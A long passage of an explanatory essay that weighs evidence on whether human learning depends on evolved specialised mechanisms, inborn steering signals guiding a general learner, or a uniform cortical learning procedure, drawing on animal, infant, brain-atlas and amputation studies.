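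Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat experienced either a light or the sweet taste, followed by either shock or illness, and got the other punishment a day later, so all the trained rats had suffered both. When tested on the sixth day, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before shock. The rats with the opposite pairings showed no sign of having learned anything.

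Adult rats might still have learned this bias from their own experience of food and stomach trouble. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested one-day-old pups. They used the texture of a cardboard floor instead of lights and noises because the pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened. The pups connected taste with illness and texture with shock, but not taste with shock or texture with illness. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is the most plausible explanation. He also notes that fewer than a dozen studies have used the full design, compared with about three thousand papers on taste aversion, and much of the best evidence comes from his own laboratory.

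These experiments are evidence that rats have an evolved prior that affects learning itself. An inborn dislike of illness would not explain the results, because the rat also has to link the illness to the taste rather than the light. Rat learning is clearly uneven, but rats could still use one procedure for both kinds of lesson, with inborn wiring that makes some connections much easier to form than others.

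### Fear of snakes and spiders

Martin Seligman generalised from results like these in 1970, proposing that evolution has prepared animals, including humans, to learn certain associations. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* explains that this "preparedness" theory predicts people will learn these associations faster, lose them more slowly, and keep them even when told that the danger has passed.

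Researchers usually test the theory by showing people pictures of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms, and following some of the pictures with an electric shock. They measure the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat. Then they show the pictures without shocks to see how long the reaction lasts. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* cites a series of studies since the 1970s in which the reaction to snakes and spiders was stronger and lasted longer.

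The whole record is less impressive. Åhs and colleagues reviewed it in 2018, found a significant result in only 10 of 27 tests, and concluded that the effect replicates poorly. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, went back to the original studies and counted 11 significant results in 26 tests. He objects that most of the studies were too small to detect a modest effect reliably, so we should expect many failures even if the effect is real. If there were no effect, only one or two of the 26 would reach significance by chance. Researchers may have left some failures unpublished, but judging from the pattern of the significant results, he thought this could not explain all of those results.

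But the effect, if there is one, is small. When Del Giudice left out the work of the group that first reported it, he estimated that the type of picture accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's responses. An experiment would need 100 to 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and the median study had 54. He thinks preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias, and he calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

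The prediction about instructions has less support. In later experiments, telling people that no more shocks would come reduced their fear of snakes and spiders as much as their fear of guns, which are too recent for people to have evolved a fear of them. Even if experiments reliably found a difference, culture could explain it, because adults have been hearing about dangerous snakes since childhood. Experiments on one-day-old rats give much better evidence about whether such differences are learned.

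The rats with the "wrong" pairing learned nothing, whereas the people who saw flowers and mushrooms did learn to react to them, and at most lost the reaction somewhat sooner. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that human learning is less constrained than rat learning, at least for fear.

### Reasoning across domains

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the term "module" in psychology, but he did not believe that the whole mind consists of modules. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) describes the features he thought typical of modules in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Among other things, a module handles one kind of information, works quickly and automatically, and is "encapsulated", meaning that it cannot use information from the rest of the mind. Visual illusions are the standard example of encapsulation. Two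 lines may still look unequal when you know that they are the same length.

Fodor argued that people cannot decide what to believe in this way, because a fact about any subject may bear on any belief. A detective might clear a suspect because of something she knows about tides or train timetables, and nobody could list in advance which facts will matter to a case. Fodor concluded that central reasoning must be able to draw on any belief. He later used this argument against Cosmides and Tooby. A mechanism for catching cheats is only useful once something has recognised that a situation involves an exchange, and whatever recognises this must handle situations of every kind.

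This does not mean Fodor would have agreed with Cannell or Sutskever. He was describing how people reason with concepts they already have, and he notoriously thought most of those concepts were innate. He also thought nobody understood how such wide-ranging reasoning was possible.

Barrett and Kurzban respond that critics misunderstand the evolutionary psychologists' claim, which is about functional specialisation. On this view, a module is a mechanism that does a particular job, and it may use information from as much of the mind as the job requires. This partly answers Fodor's objection, but it also weakens the claim, because "finding the beliefs that are relevant to a question" is a particular job too.

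Another reply is that specialised parts can produce broad competence when they work together. Playing the piano from sheet music, for example, might combine recognising shapes, keeping time and moving the fingers. *Cognitive Plasticity and Cortical Modules* proposes that an animal's ability to learn new skills depends on which specialised circuits it has, how flexibly it can coordinate them, and how far it can customise them. Flexible coordination could add a great deal, since twenty specialised routines can form 160,000 (20^4) different sequences of four if repeats are allowed.

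But the learner still has to find the useful sequence among the 160,000, and for a skill that no ancestor had, the answer isn't inborn. Whatever process finds it must work across domains. This reply can therefore explain the range of human learning only by including a general learner, though one with much less left to do than Cannell's. *Duplications and domain-generality*, by Endress, also rejects a simple choice between specialised and general mechanisms in humans, drawing on research that includes associative learning and artificial languages.

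### LeCun, Hassabis and chess

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about this question, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess. People are too slow and have too little memory to search through the possible moves, so machines play far better than they do, although robots still can't do what any cat can.

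Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, "in the Turing Machine sense", given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation.) He acknowledged that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, does not play perfectly. But he was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

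Goldfeder and three colleagues, including LeCun, responded in February 2026. They deny that they have confused the two ideas, and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, and people adapt very well only within the range of tasks that they evolved to address.

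Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". Both sides accept that people can learn many kinds of things, that nobody can learn everything, and that a finite learner has to favour some problems over others. Hassabis calls such a learner general and LeCun does not.

The theoretical arguments on both sides apply to too many things to settle much about people. Whether something is a Turing machine depends on what it can compute once it has the right program. Cannell's Intel 486 would qualify with enough memory, but it learns nothing until someone writes a learning program for it. Hassabis therefore needs evidence about how people find their "programs", which the comparison with Turing machines does not provide.

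The "tiny sliver" claim has the same problem. If a hundred switches controlled the lamp instead of twenty, they would have about 1.27 × 10^30 settings. A rule without any shortcut would take one bit per setting to write down, far more than all the world's computers can store. People, chess engines and every future AI system will therefore fail to learn nearly all the possible rules. But nearly all of those rules have no pattern and are of no use to anyone.

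Goldfeder and colleagues' more substantial claim is that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for. Calculus and programming look like counterexamples. The researchers could answer that people learn these by reusing older abilities, which is roughly what the brain scans of programming students suggest. But then they need to say in advance which new tasks fall within the evolved range. Otherwise they could add any task to the range once somebody has learned it, and no evidence could count against the claim.

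Some of their examples do not test learning very well either. They mention that people cannot echolocate as well as some animals can. This is partly because people lack the right ears and voices. Some blind people also learn to get around by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes.

The chess example has a similar weakness. LeCun himself blames people's limited speed and memory, which would also hold back a perfectly general learner with a slow brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions in a second. A person examining one position per second would need more than six years, without sleep, to get through as many. Losing to such a machine is very weak evidence about how well people learn. If anything, it is surprising that people get so good at a game none of their ancestors played. But this gives Hassabis only limited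 support, because people designed chess, like mathematical notation, to suit themselves.

To separate specialised learning from limited speed and memory, researchers would need pairs of tasks that require the same amount of searching and remembering but differ in content. The route-finding experiments that Chollet cites nearly meet this condition, because the number of possible routes is the same whether people look for the shortest or the longest. Speed and memory do not easily explain why people did so much worse at finding the longest route, so they probably have a prior that favours short routes. But that prior may come from practice, because people look for short routes all their lives and rarely want long ones. A better test would train people on both tasks and compare how quickly they improve.

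## The case for a general learner guided by inborn signals and culture

The third view holds that human learning is uneven largely because people want, and therefore practise, some things more than others, as may be the case with short routes. On this view, evolution gave the learner little knowledge but strongly influenced what it finds rewarding, what it attends to and what it learns first. Other people then supply most of the lessons.

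### Learning and steering

Byrnes has worked out this view in the most detail. His *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, made up of the parts he thinks learn from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem controls some behaviour by itself, such as vomiting, and sends the signals that the Learning Subsystem learns from. According to Byrnes, the cortex learns in a vaguely similar way in people and squirrels, but people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts mainly because their brainstems reward different things.

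Byrnes also explains why the Steering Subsystem needs crude senses of its own, such as the bird detector in a mouse's brainstem. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise the expanding dark blob of an approaching bird. But nothing determines in advance which neurons will store the pattern, so genes can't wire those neurons to the circuit for running away. Much of this cruder vision takes place in the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain.

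The same reasoning makes it hard for the theory to explain why people feel ashamed when a colleague they admire catches them in a mistake, since no inborn detector can pick out an admired colleague. Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. For example, a child might flinch whenever something small and dark scuttles towards her. A Thought Assessor for flinching receives inputs from many neurons and strengthens its connections to those that were active just before she flinched. These come to include the neurons for the concept of a spider, so eventually she flinches when somebody merely tells her there is one on her back. In this way, a crude inborn reaction could become attached to ideas that none of her ancestors had.

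Byrnes is unsure which inborn signals a learner needs to become generally intelligent. His first candidate is curiosity, but he suspects the learner also needs a drive to attend to people and language, because with curiosity alone it might study the shapes of clouds forever. Both drives may matter only early on, since someone who has learned that information is useful will look for it anyway. He thinks guilt and sympathy are unnecessary, because he has known sociopaths who understood science and carried out elaborate plans. But those people grew up among parents and teachers who mostly had the usual instincts, so they are poor evidence about whether a whole society could do without those instincts.

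### Marblestone's loss functions

A loss function is a formula that measures how badly a network is doing, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. In pre-training, a language model has one simple loss function, based on how well it predicts the next piece of text. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suspects that the brain has many. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel his "personal hunch" that evolution may have built different loss functions for different brain areas and switched them on at different stages of development, so that they would act as a curriculum.

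Marblestone's essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, describes a 2012 computer model that shows how such a curriculum might work. The model starts with a simple visual cue for one object moving another, and it labels the likely mover as a hand. It also has a face detector, which it uses to find eyes. By assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands, it learns to judge where a person is looking. An infant with this skill could attend to whatever a parent was attending to, which would help the infant learn words and copy actions. The model shows that this skill can be learned with only a little inborn guidance, but it doesn't show that infants learn it this way.

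Some evidence suggests that brains have many teaching signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to a different compartment of their centre for associative learning. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the song of an older tutor, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. The bird has to learn the tutor's song, so it inherits mainly a tendency to copy and a way to check the copy.

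Marblestone also cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that a circuit needs distinctive cells to wire itself correctly without learning, whereas the cortex can repeat a few types many times. This fits a complicated Steering Subsystem. But the hypothalamus and brainstem also regulate temperature, hormones and breathing, and we can't tell from a count of cell types how many are involved in teaching the cortex. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as far from validated in its details.

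### How an interest in faces could become expertise

Faces are the best-studied example of how inborn attention might lead to a learned skill. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a model with two processes. Conspec, an inborn detector below the cortex, turns a newborn towards anything with the rough geometry of a face. Conlearn, a cortical process, learns from what the infant then sees. Conspec contains no knowledge of any particular face, but it gives Conlearn far more exposure to faces to learn from. Byrnes puts a three-month-old's waking experience at about 4 million seconds. If an inborn preference raised the share spent looking at faces from 5% to 25%, the infant would get an extra 800,000 seconds of practice, or about 220 hours.

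Newborns do seem to have a crude preference of this sort. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, they prefer faces, but also top-heavy patterns that resemble faces. By three months they prefer only faces, which suggests that experience has refined the preference. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) found that neurons in this brain region responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, faster than to photographs of faces.

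In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether expertise with faces requires seeing them. They raised three macaques that never saw a face. Their caregivers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys. Macaques normally develop "face patches", areas of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to objects, over about their first six months. The three monkeys had no normal face patches, although they developed areas for hands, bodies and scenes. Even with so few monkeys, this is strong evidence against a face module that develops regardless of what the animal sees.

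The experiment also poses a problem for Conspec. When the monkeys finally saw pictures of faces, they did not look at them more than at other things. They preferred hands, which had mattered most to them in anyone they met. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate. But the monkeys might have been born with a preference that faded during months without faces. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, accept that newborn primates prefer face-like images. They trace the later face areas to a general feature of the visual cortex, which has a map of the visual field at birth and favours small, curved shapes near the centre of gaze. In an earlier letter, Livingstone supported the two-process model but rejected the idea of an actual face template. The inborn guidance may therefore be much less specific than a face detector, and primates may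 learn the rest through ordinary rewards such as food and company.

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) found in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* that neurons in the monkey superior colliculus prefer faces within 50 milliseconds, well before the face patches do. But when they inactivated the main relay from the eye to the cortex, the response almost disappeared, so this detector seems to depend on early visual cortex. That also complicates Byrnes's theory, in which early visual cortex learns from scratch and so can't supply a fixed signal at birth. Perhaps the circuit works differently in newborns, or early visual cortex is orderly enough for genes to connect it to a detector. The second possibility would make his distinction between learning and steering less clear.

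### What fits in a genome

Supporters of this view often point out that the genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes.

Patel gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes, which assumes each base is stored as a whole byte (8 bits). As he says, only a small part of the genome is relevant to the brain.

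The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording only whether each one is strong or weak would take one bit per synapse, or 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. Recording which of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take 37 bits per synapse, or about 460 terabytes. So people can't inherit a separate value for every synapse, as if evolution had trained a network and copied it into each child.

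The calculation does not rule out detailed inborn circuits that follow compact rules. Suppose a sheet of 1,000 by 1,000 neurons must connect to another of the same size. Listing each neuron's partner would take about 20 million bits, but the rule "connect to the neuron in the same row and column" takes one line. Brains use similar rules. Arcaro and Livingstone describe how gradients of signalling molecules set the axes of the brain's maps for vision, touch, hearing and movement. The genome's 775 megabytes have plenty of room for such rules, since 1% of that space could hold the text of about a dozen novels.

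Patel argues that reward functions suit a small genome especially well because a programmer can often write one in a single line. This is true of "reward sweetness" if a sweetness detector already exists. But "reward the respect of important people" is short only because English has words for respect and importance, and a brain would need something like Thought Assessors to find out what those words refer to. Compactness is also a weak reason to prefer reward functions over other inborn rules, since a rule for wiring a circuit can be just as short.

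The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019, but he drew a very different conclusion from Byrnes. Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, so Zador thinks much of their ability comes from inborn circuits, which evolution has had to compress into wiring rules. He suggests the compression may even help animals in new situations, because a short set of rules can't describe every circuit separately and has to capture what they have in common. In 2024 he and his colleagues reported that they could compress the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, then rebuild networks that performed nearly as well as the originals without further training. A small genome could therefore encode skills as well as rewards, so its size is only weak evidence for Byrnes's view over the specialised one.

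### Selecting networks for how well they learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, point out that models like Zador's pass learned weights directly to the next generation, while animals do not inherit what their parents learned. In their own simulation, each artificial network inherits starting weights, trains briefly on a task and then receives a score. The best networks have offspring, which inherit the weights their parents had before training, plus random noise, so selection favours good starting points for learning.

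In one task, the networks had to learn which attributes go with which items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. A network with random starting weights needed 1,597 passes through the data on average. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed 148. Yet the networks' error had stayed flat or risen over those generations, so they had inherited an aptitude for the task but not the ability to do it. In the other task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, the evolved networks lasted about 5 steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. Midler and Vazquez report faster learning only for the first task.

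The study appeared in August 2026 as a preprint with public reviews, and the journal eLife judged it useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that the offspring inherit every weight in the network, which is implausible for real evolution. The simulation therefore has no genomic bottleneck. The same reviewer wanted a comparison in which networks repeatedly train a little and receive noise without any selection, to measure how much selection contributes to the results. Another reviewer argued that the method was largely a rediscovery, in a line of work going back to 1987, and that the results might depend heavily on settings such as the amount of training in each generation.

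The most relevant criticism is that the networks evolved on the same task they later learned quickly. A more realistic simulation would evolve them on many tasks and then test them on a new one. The simulated evolution also changes the starting weights but not the rewards, so the study doesn't test whether Byrnes and Marblestone are right about steering. It does illustrate how evolution might make learning faster without supplying any usable knowledge. One reviewer guessed that selection had simply led the networks to represent every item differently, which would be fairly broad preparation.

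### Culture as a source of skills

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, gives culture a larger role than Byrnes does. She argues that people learn from others some of the mental abilities they use to learn, as well as facts and skills. These abilities include imitation and "mind-reading", which means working out what other people think and want. In her account, children inherit less genetically, including a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general learning. Heyes compares mind-reading to reading print. Literate adults have a brain area specialised for text, but writing is too recent for evolution to have produced that area, so a specialised mechanism in an adult may well be learned.

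To imitate a smile, a baby has to connect the sight of someone else's face with the feeling of moving her own. Heyes thinks babies learn these connections from mirrors, from adults who copy them, and from doing the same thing as someone else at the same time. She would be wrong if newborns could already imitate. According to many books, newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, but Byrnes notes in an article on learning from scratch that flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. The tongue experiments are therefore weak evidence against Heyes, but this doesn't show that imitation is learned.

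A more serious problem for the comparison with print is that nearly all children learn to imitate and mind-read, while reading usually takes years of deliberate teaching, and many societies never had writing. Heyes can answer that children everywhere get the lessons they need from everyday life with other people. But apes raised by humans get many of the same lessons and don't develop the same abilities. If the starter kit explains the difference, human mind-reading depends more on genes than the comparison suggests.

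In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans do so well because each generation inherits techniques that no individual could have invented alone. He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. Patel, drawing on Henrich, mentions a bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows about ten steps correctly. People could only have found such a recipe by trial and error over generations.

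*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), a forum post about AI forecasting, estimates how much faster culture advances than genetic evolution. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster. These numbers are guesses, and an update to a brain may carry much less useful information than a generation of selection, but the gap is large enough that culture would still be faster if the estimate were considerably off. Pope concludes that the breadth of human abilities came from better "training data", which each generation passed on and extended, rather than from a small change in the brain's design.

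Culture explains why people today can do so much more than people with similar brains could 50,000 years ago. It explains less well why humans could accumulate so much knowledge in the first place. A chimpanzee would not learn calculus, however well it was taught. Someone also has to make each discovery before others can pass it on. Henrich's argument therefore implies that each person has less to work out alone, but it still requires a learner able to absorb lessons on almost any subject. If most of the content comes from other people, the genome supplies less of it, and the learning procedure probably has to be more general.

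### How the predictions differ

If inborn signals steer a general learner, infants with different inborn interests should become good at different things even in the same surroundings. A pure general-purpose view does not predict this unless the infants also differ in how well they learn. *Difference in Visual Social Predispositions Between Newborns at Low- and High-risk* found that newborns with a family history of autism looked more at upside-down face-like patterns and random motion than other newborns did. The steering view predicts that such infants will get less practice with faces, and that drawing their attention to faces early should improve their later skill. The researchers say they need a larger sample. Familial risk may also affect the cortex directly, so only an experiment that changes what infants attend to would isolate the effect of attention.

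The steering view and the specialised view differ over what happens when people attend to something evolution did not prepare them for. On the steering view, a general learner should develop expertise in it, and perhaps a dedicated brain area. Arcaro and Livingstone report that young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed areas for those symbols, and that people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have areas that respond to its characters. A defender of specialised learning could reply that all these tasks use an evolved visual system. Similar results for subjects that have little to do with vision would be harder to explain that way.

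Marblestone's version also predicts that timing matters. If evolution switches loss functions on in a useful order, an artificial network that follows the same order should learn more from a child's experience than one that has all the loss functions from the start or one that only predicts what comes next. Nobody yet knows the brain's sequence, but researchers could try plausible ones. If a single simple loss function worked just as well on the same data, his hunch would be much less appealing.

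## Does the cortex use one learning procedure everywhere?

Byrnes and Cannell think the cortex learns in roughly the same way throughout. If they are right, seeing, speaking and planning differ because of what each part of the cortex connects to, the inputs it has received and the signals that train it. If instead each area learns in its own way, the cortex is itself a collection of specialised learners.

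*Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter* describes the cortex as a fairly uniform-looking sheet, about 2 mm thick in the rhesus monkey and conventionally divided into six layers. Each layer has typical connections. In the sensory areas, for example, signals from the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) arrive mainly in layer 4. Neurons there amplify the signals by exciting one another, while other neurons inhibit their neighbours and keep the activity from spreading. But the cortex is not completely uniform, and in the early twentieth century Korbinian Brodmann divided it into 52 areas by the size, density and arrangement of the neurons.

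### Structure, learning rule and computation

People who call the cortex uniform may mean that its areas share a structure, a learning rule or a computation. The structure is the layers, cell types and connections. The learning rule determines how the connections change with experience, and the computation is what an area does with its input from moment to moment. If an engineer trains one artificial network on photographs and an identical one on recorded speech, the two have the same structure and learning rule but come to perform different computations, with one detecting edges and the other detecting vowels. Two patches of cortex could have identical wiring but different learning rules if the same burst of activity strengthened connections in one and weakened them in the other.

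In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project asked Adam Marblestone whether the brain might rely on a small number of algorithms. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, Marblestone finds it more plausible that cortical areas share a learning rule than that they all perform the same computation. He finds it more plausible still that they share only a communication interface, in which case each area might learn and compute in its own way but exchange signals in a common format.

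Marblestone suspected that evolution had adjusted the cortex in ways that the brain maps of the time were too coarse to show. He compared cortical areas to hands and feet, which grow from related genetic programs but differ in important ways. He was already developing his idea that one powerful learning rule accounts for most learning, with different loss functions in different areas. He would consider even 20 or 30 basic processes in the whole brain a small number, because scientists could hope to understand them all and use them in AI.

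The learning rule matters most for forecasting, because an engineer who has the right rule can train a system to perform the computations, while knowing that two cortical areas look alike is of little use.

### Regional differences in cells and genes

*Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad, Close and colleagues, 2023) compared eight areas of the human cortex by sorting more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from five donors according to which genes were active. All 24 broad classes of cell appeared in every area. Even the motor cortex, which has no distinct layer 4, contains the kind of neuron that fills layer 4 elsewhere. This is good evidence for a common structure, at least at a coarse level.

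The proportions vary much more. The layer 4 type makes up from 3% to 30% of an area's excitatory neurons, and a rarer type in layer 5 makes up from 0.1% to 5%. The primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, is especially unusual. It has about 4.5 excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one, compared with 2 in the other areas, and Jorstad and colleagues found several types of neuron only there. In mice, however, the primary visual cortex is much like the rest of the cortex, so a mammal can learn to see without this specialisation.

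Some of these differences appear before birth. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* maps more than 18 million cells from the fetal cortex. Most areas blend gradually into their neighbours, but a sharp boundary already separates the primary and secondary visual cortex by the twentieth week of pregnancy. The fetus has seen nothing by then, so visual experience cannot have created the boundary.

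Regions of the cortex could have different proportions of cells and still share a learning rule, just as engineers routinely use one rule to train networks whose layers differ in size. Differences in the chemistry of the connections are stronger evidence against a uniform procedure. Palmer, Song and colleagues (2026) report some in *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*. They found the same 24 classes of cell in nine regions from six donors, but the machinery that regulates calcium inside neurons varies from the front of the cortex to the back. Several families of receptor also have different components in sensory areas than in areas that combine the senses.

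Calcium helps determine whether a synapse becomes stronger or weaker, so these differences could mean that the areas have different learning rules. They could also mean that a single rule runs faster in some areas than in others, as Byrnes allows. Nobody can yet work out a learning rule from a list of active genes. To tell which explanation is true, researchers would have to stimulate synapses from several areas in the same way and compare how they change.

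### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Another way to test whether an area can learn a different job is to give it different input. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this in newborn ferrets by redirecting nerve fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus that supplies the auditory cortex. These fibres would normally have gone to the superior colliculus in the midbrain. The researchers did not touch the connections within the cortex.

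In 2000 Sharma, Angelucci and Sur described how rewiring changed the auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, neurons that respond to lines at the same angle sit together in patches, and the patches form an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex also developed these patches. Its neurons were about as selective for angle as those in the visual cortex, but the map was less orderly. Its horizontal connections had also changed, to a pattern between those of normal auditory and visual cortex.

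In the same year, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights even when they had to rely mainly on the rewired pathway. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets became much worse at detecting lights on the affected side. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart through the rewired pathway, but they could not make out stripes as fine as they could through a normal visual pathway.

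The poorer vision might mean that auditory cortex is less suited to processing visual signals. But it might also be due to the input, because the redirected fibres do not normally carry signals towards the visual cortex.

The experiments are good evidence that two sensory areas can learn in similar ways, but they don't show that the whole cortex can. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that the two areas have similar basic circuits, and that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex instead. They think both areas already perform a similar operation on whatever input arrives, which Sur's group had also suggested. Makin and Krakauer present this as an argument against reorganisation, but it is very close to what supporters of cortical uniformity believe about the sensory areas.

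Critics also point out that a ferret can detect a light without using the map of angles. But telling striped patterns apart requires some spatial detail, so the auditory cortex probably did more than detect a flash. A better objection is that the auditory cortex might contain a dormant program for vision, which visual signals switch on, since every cell carries the whole genome. The ferret experiments cannot rule this out, because ferrets descend from animals with eyes and could have inherited such a program.

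### The visual cortex of people born blind

Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex of blind people when they read Braille or listen to complicated sounds. In 2011 Bedny and colleagues reported that it also responds to language. In people blind from birth, the left visual cortex was more active when they understood sentences than when they listened to degraded speech, even though the degraded speech was the harder task. The activity also depended on word meanings and sentence structure. Bedny and colleagues concluded that a brain region does not need special inborn circuitry to take part in language. In 2017 Bedny described human cortical areas at birth as "cognitively pluripotent", meaning that they can take on many unrelated functions.

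Makin and Krakauer disagree, pointing out that activity in an area doesn't show that the person is using it. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled the number of errors that blind people made in reading Braille. But such pulses can affect other parts of the brain too. The pulses in this experiment also disrupted reading more than pulses over the brain's touch area for the hand did, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. In another study, pulses over the visual cortex interfered with blind people's processing of word meanings. Makin and Krakauer infer that the Braille errors may not have come from a problem with touch, which fits fairly well with Bedny's claim about language.

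Their own explanation is that an area keeps its usual job but does it with a different sense. One region of visual cortex responds to pictures of body parts in sighted people, and to hands recognised by touch in blind people. Many of these areas also respond weakly to touch or sound in sighted people. A study of three cats deafened shortly after birth supports the same explanation. Researchers cooled an area that normally locates sounds, which temporarily switched it off, and the deaf cats could then hardly locate things by sight on the opposite side. Cooling the same area in cats that could hear did not affect their sight. Cooling the deaf cats' primary auditory cortex did not affect their sight either, so their earliest auditory area had not become a visual one.

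This explanation is less convincing for language. Locating a sound is much like locating a light, but understanding a sentence is not much like either. Makin and Krakauer reply that the experiments on complex tasks have too many other possible explanations to be decisive. If Bedny is right, though, the visual cortex can learn something very unlike vision, which would be much better evidence for a general learning rule than the ferret experiments are. Experiments that precisely disrupt the area would be more persuasive than further scans, because they would show whether blind people need it for language.

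Makin and Krakauer's most striking evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts. After surgeons removed the cataracts, children as old as 12 could see some things immediately and were fooled by the same visual illusions as other people. If other functions had completely taken over their visual cortex, the children should have had to learn to see first. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that some light may have reached the children's eyes before surgery, but the results suggest that the original wiring survives and that any new functions are added to it.

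### Body maps after amputation

The touch area of the cortex contains a map of the body, with the hand next to the face. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes a study of monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm. The arm's entire territory, 10 to 14 mm of cortex, now responded to touches on the face. The researchers called this "massive cortical reorganization". Makin and Krakauer reply that signals from the face probably cross into the arm's pathway in the brainstem, before they reach the cortex. When other researchers silenced the brainstem relay that normally serves the hand, the hand's territory stopped responding to the face.

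In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before and after they lost an arm, following one of them for five years after the operation. They compared them with 16 able-bodied people and also scanned 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. Before the operation, the three participants tapped each finger in turn. Afterwards they tried to do the same with the phantom hand, which they could still feel. A program trained on the earlier scans identified which phantom finger each person was moving in their last scan, with 67% accuracy for one participant and about 90% for the others, well above chance. The cortical area for the lips had not spread into the area for the hand.

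Three people is a very small sample, but each served as their own comparison, and the larger group of amputees had similar maps. These results are strong evidence against large-scale rewiring in adults. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have reported remapping in children.

The study does not refute general learning. The participants were still trying to move the missing hand, and Schone and colleagues think that signals from elsewhere in the brain can maintain the map. The hand area therefore still had its old function, and the amputation gave it nothing new to learn. In that situation, we would expect a general learner to retain what it had learned over decades of controlling the hand.

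Makin and Krakauer make a stronger claim that matters more for general learning. They argue that brain areas cannot take on really new functions at any age, and that each area's function is largely fixed at birth. They say that real reorganisation would require new input, a new computation and an effect on behaviour, and that none of the classic studies convincingly shows all three. They also point out that most babies who have strokes around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, although their brains are as flexible as they will ever be. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they use the matching areas on the right, which already contribute to language in healthy people.

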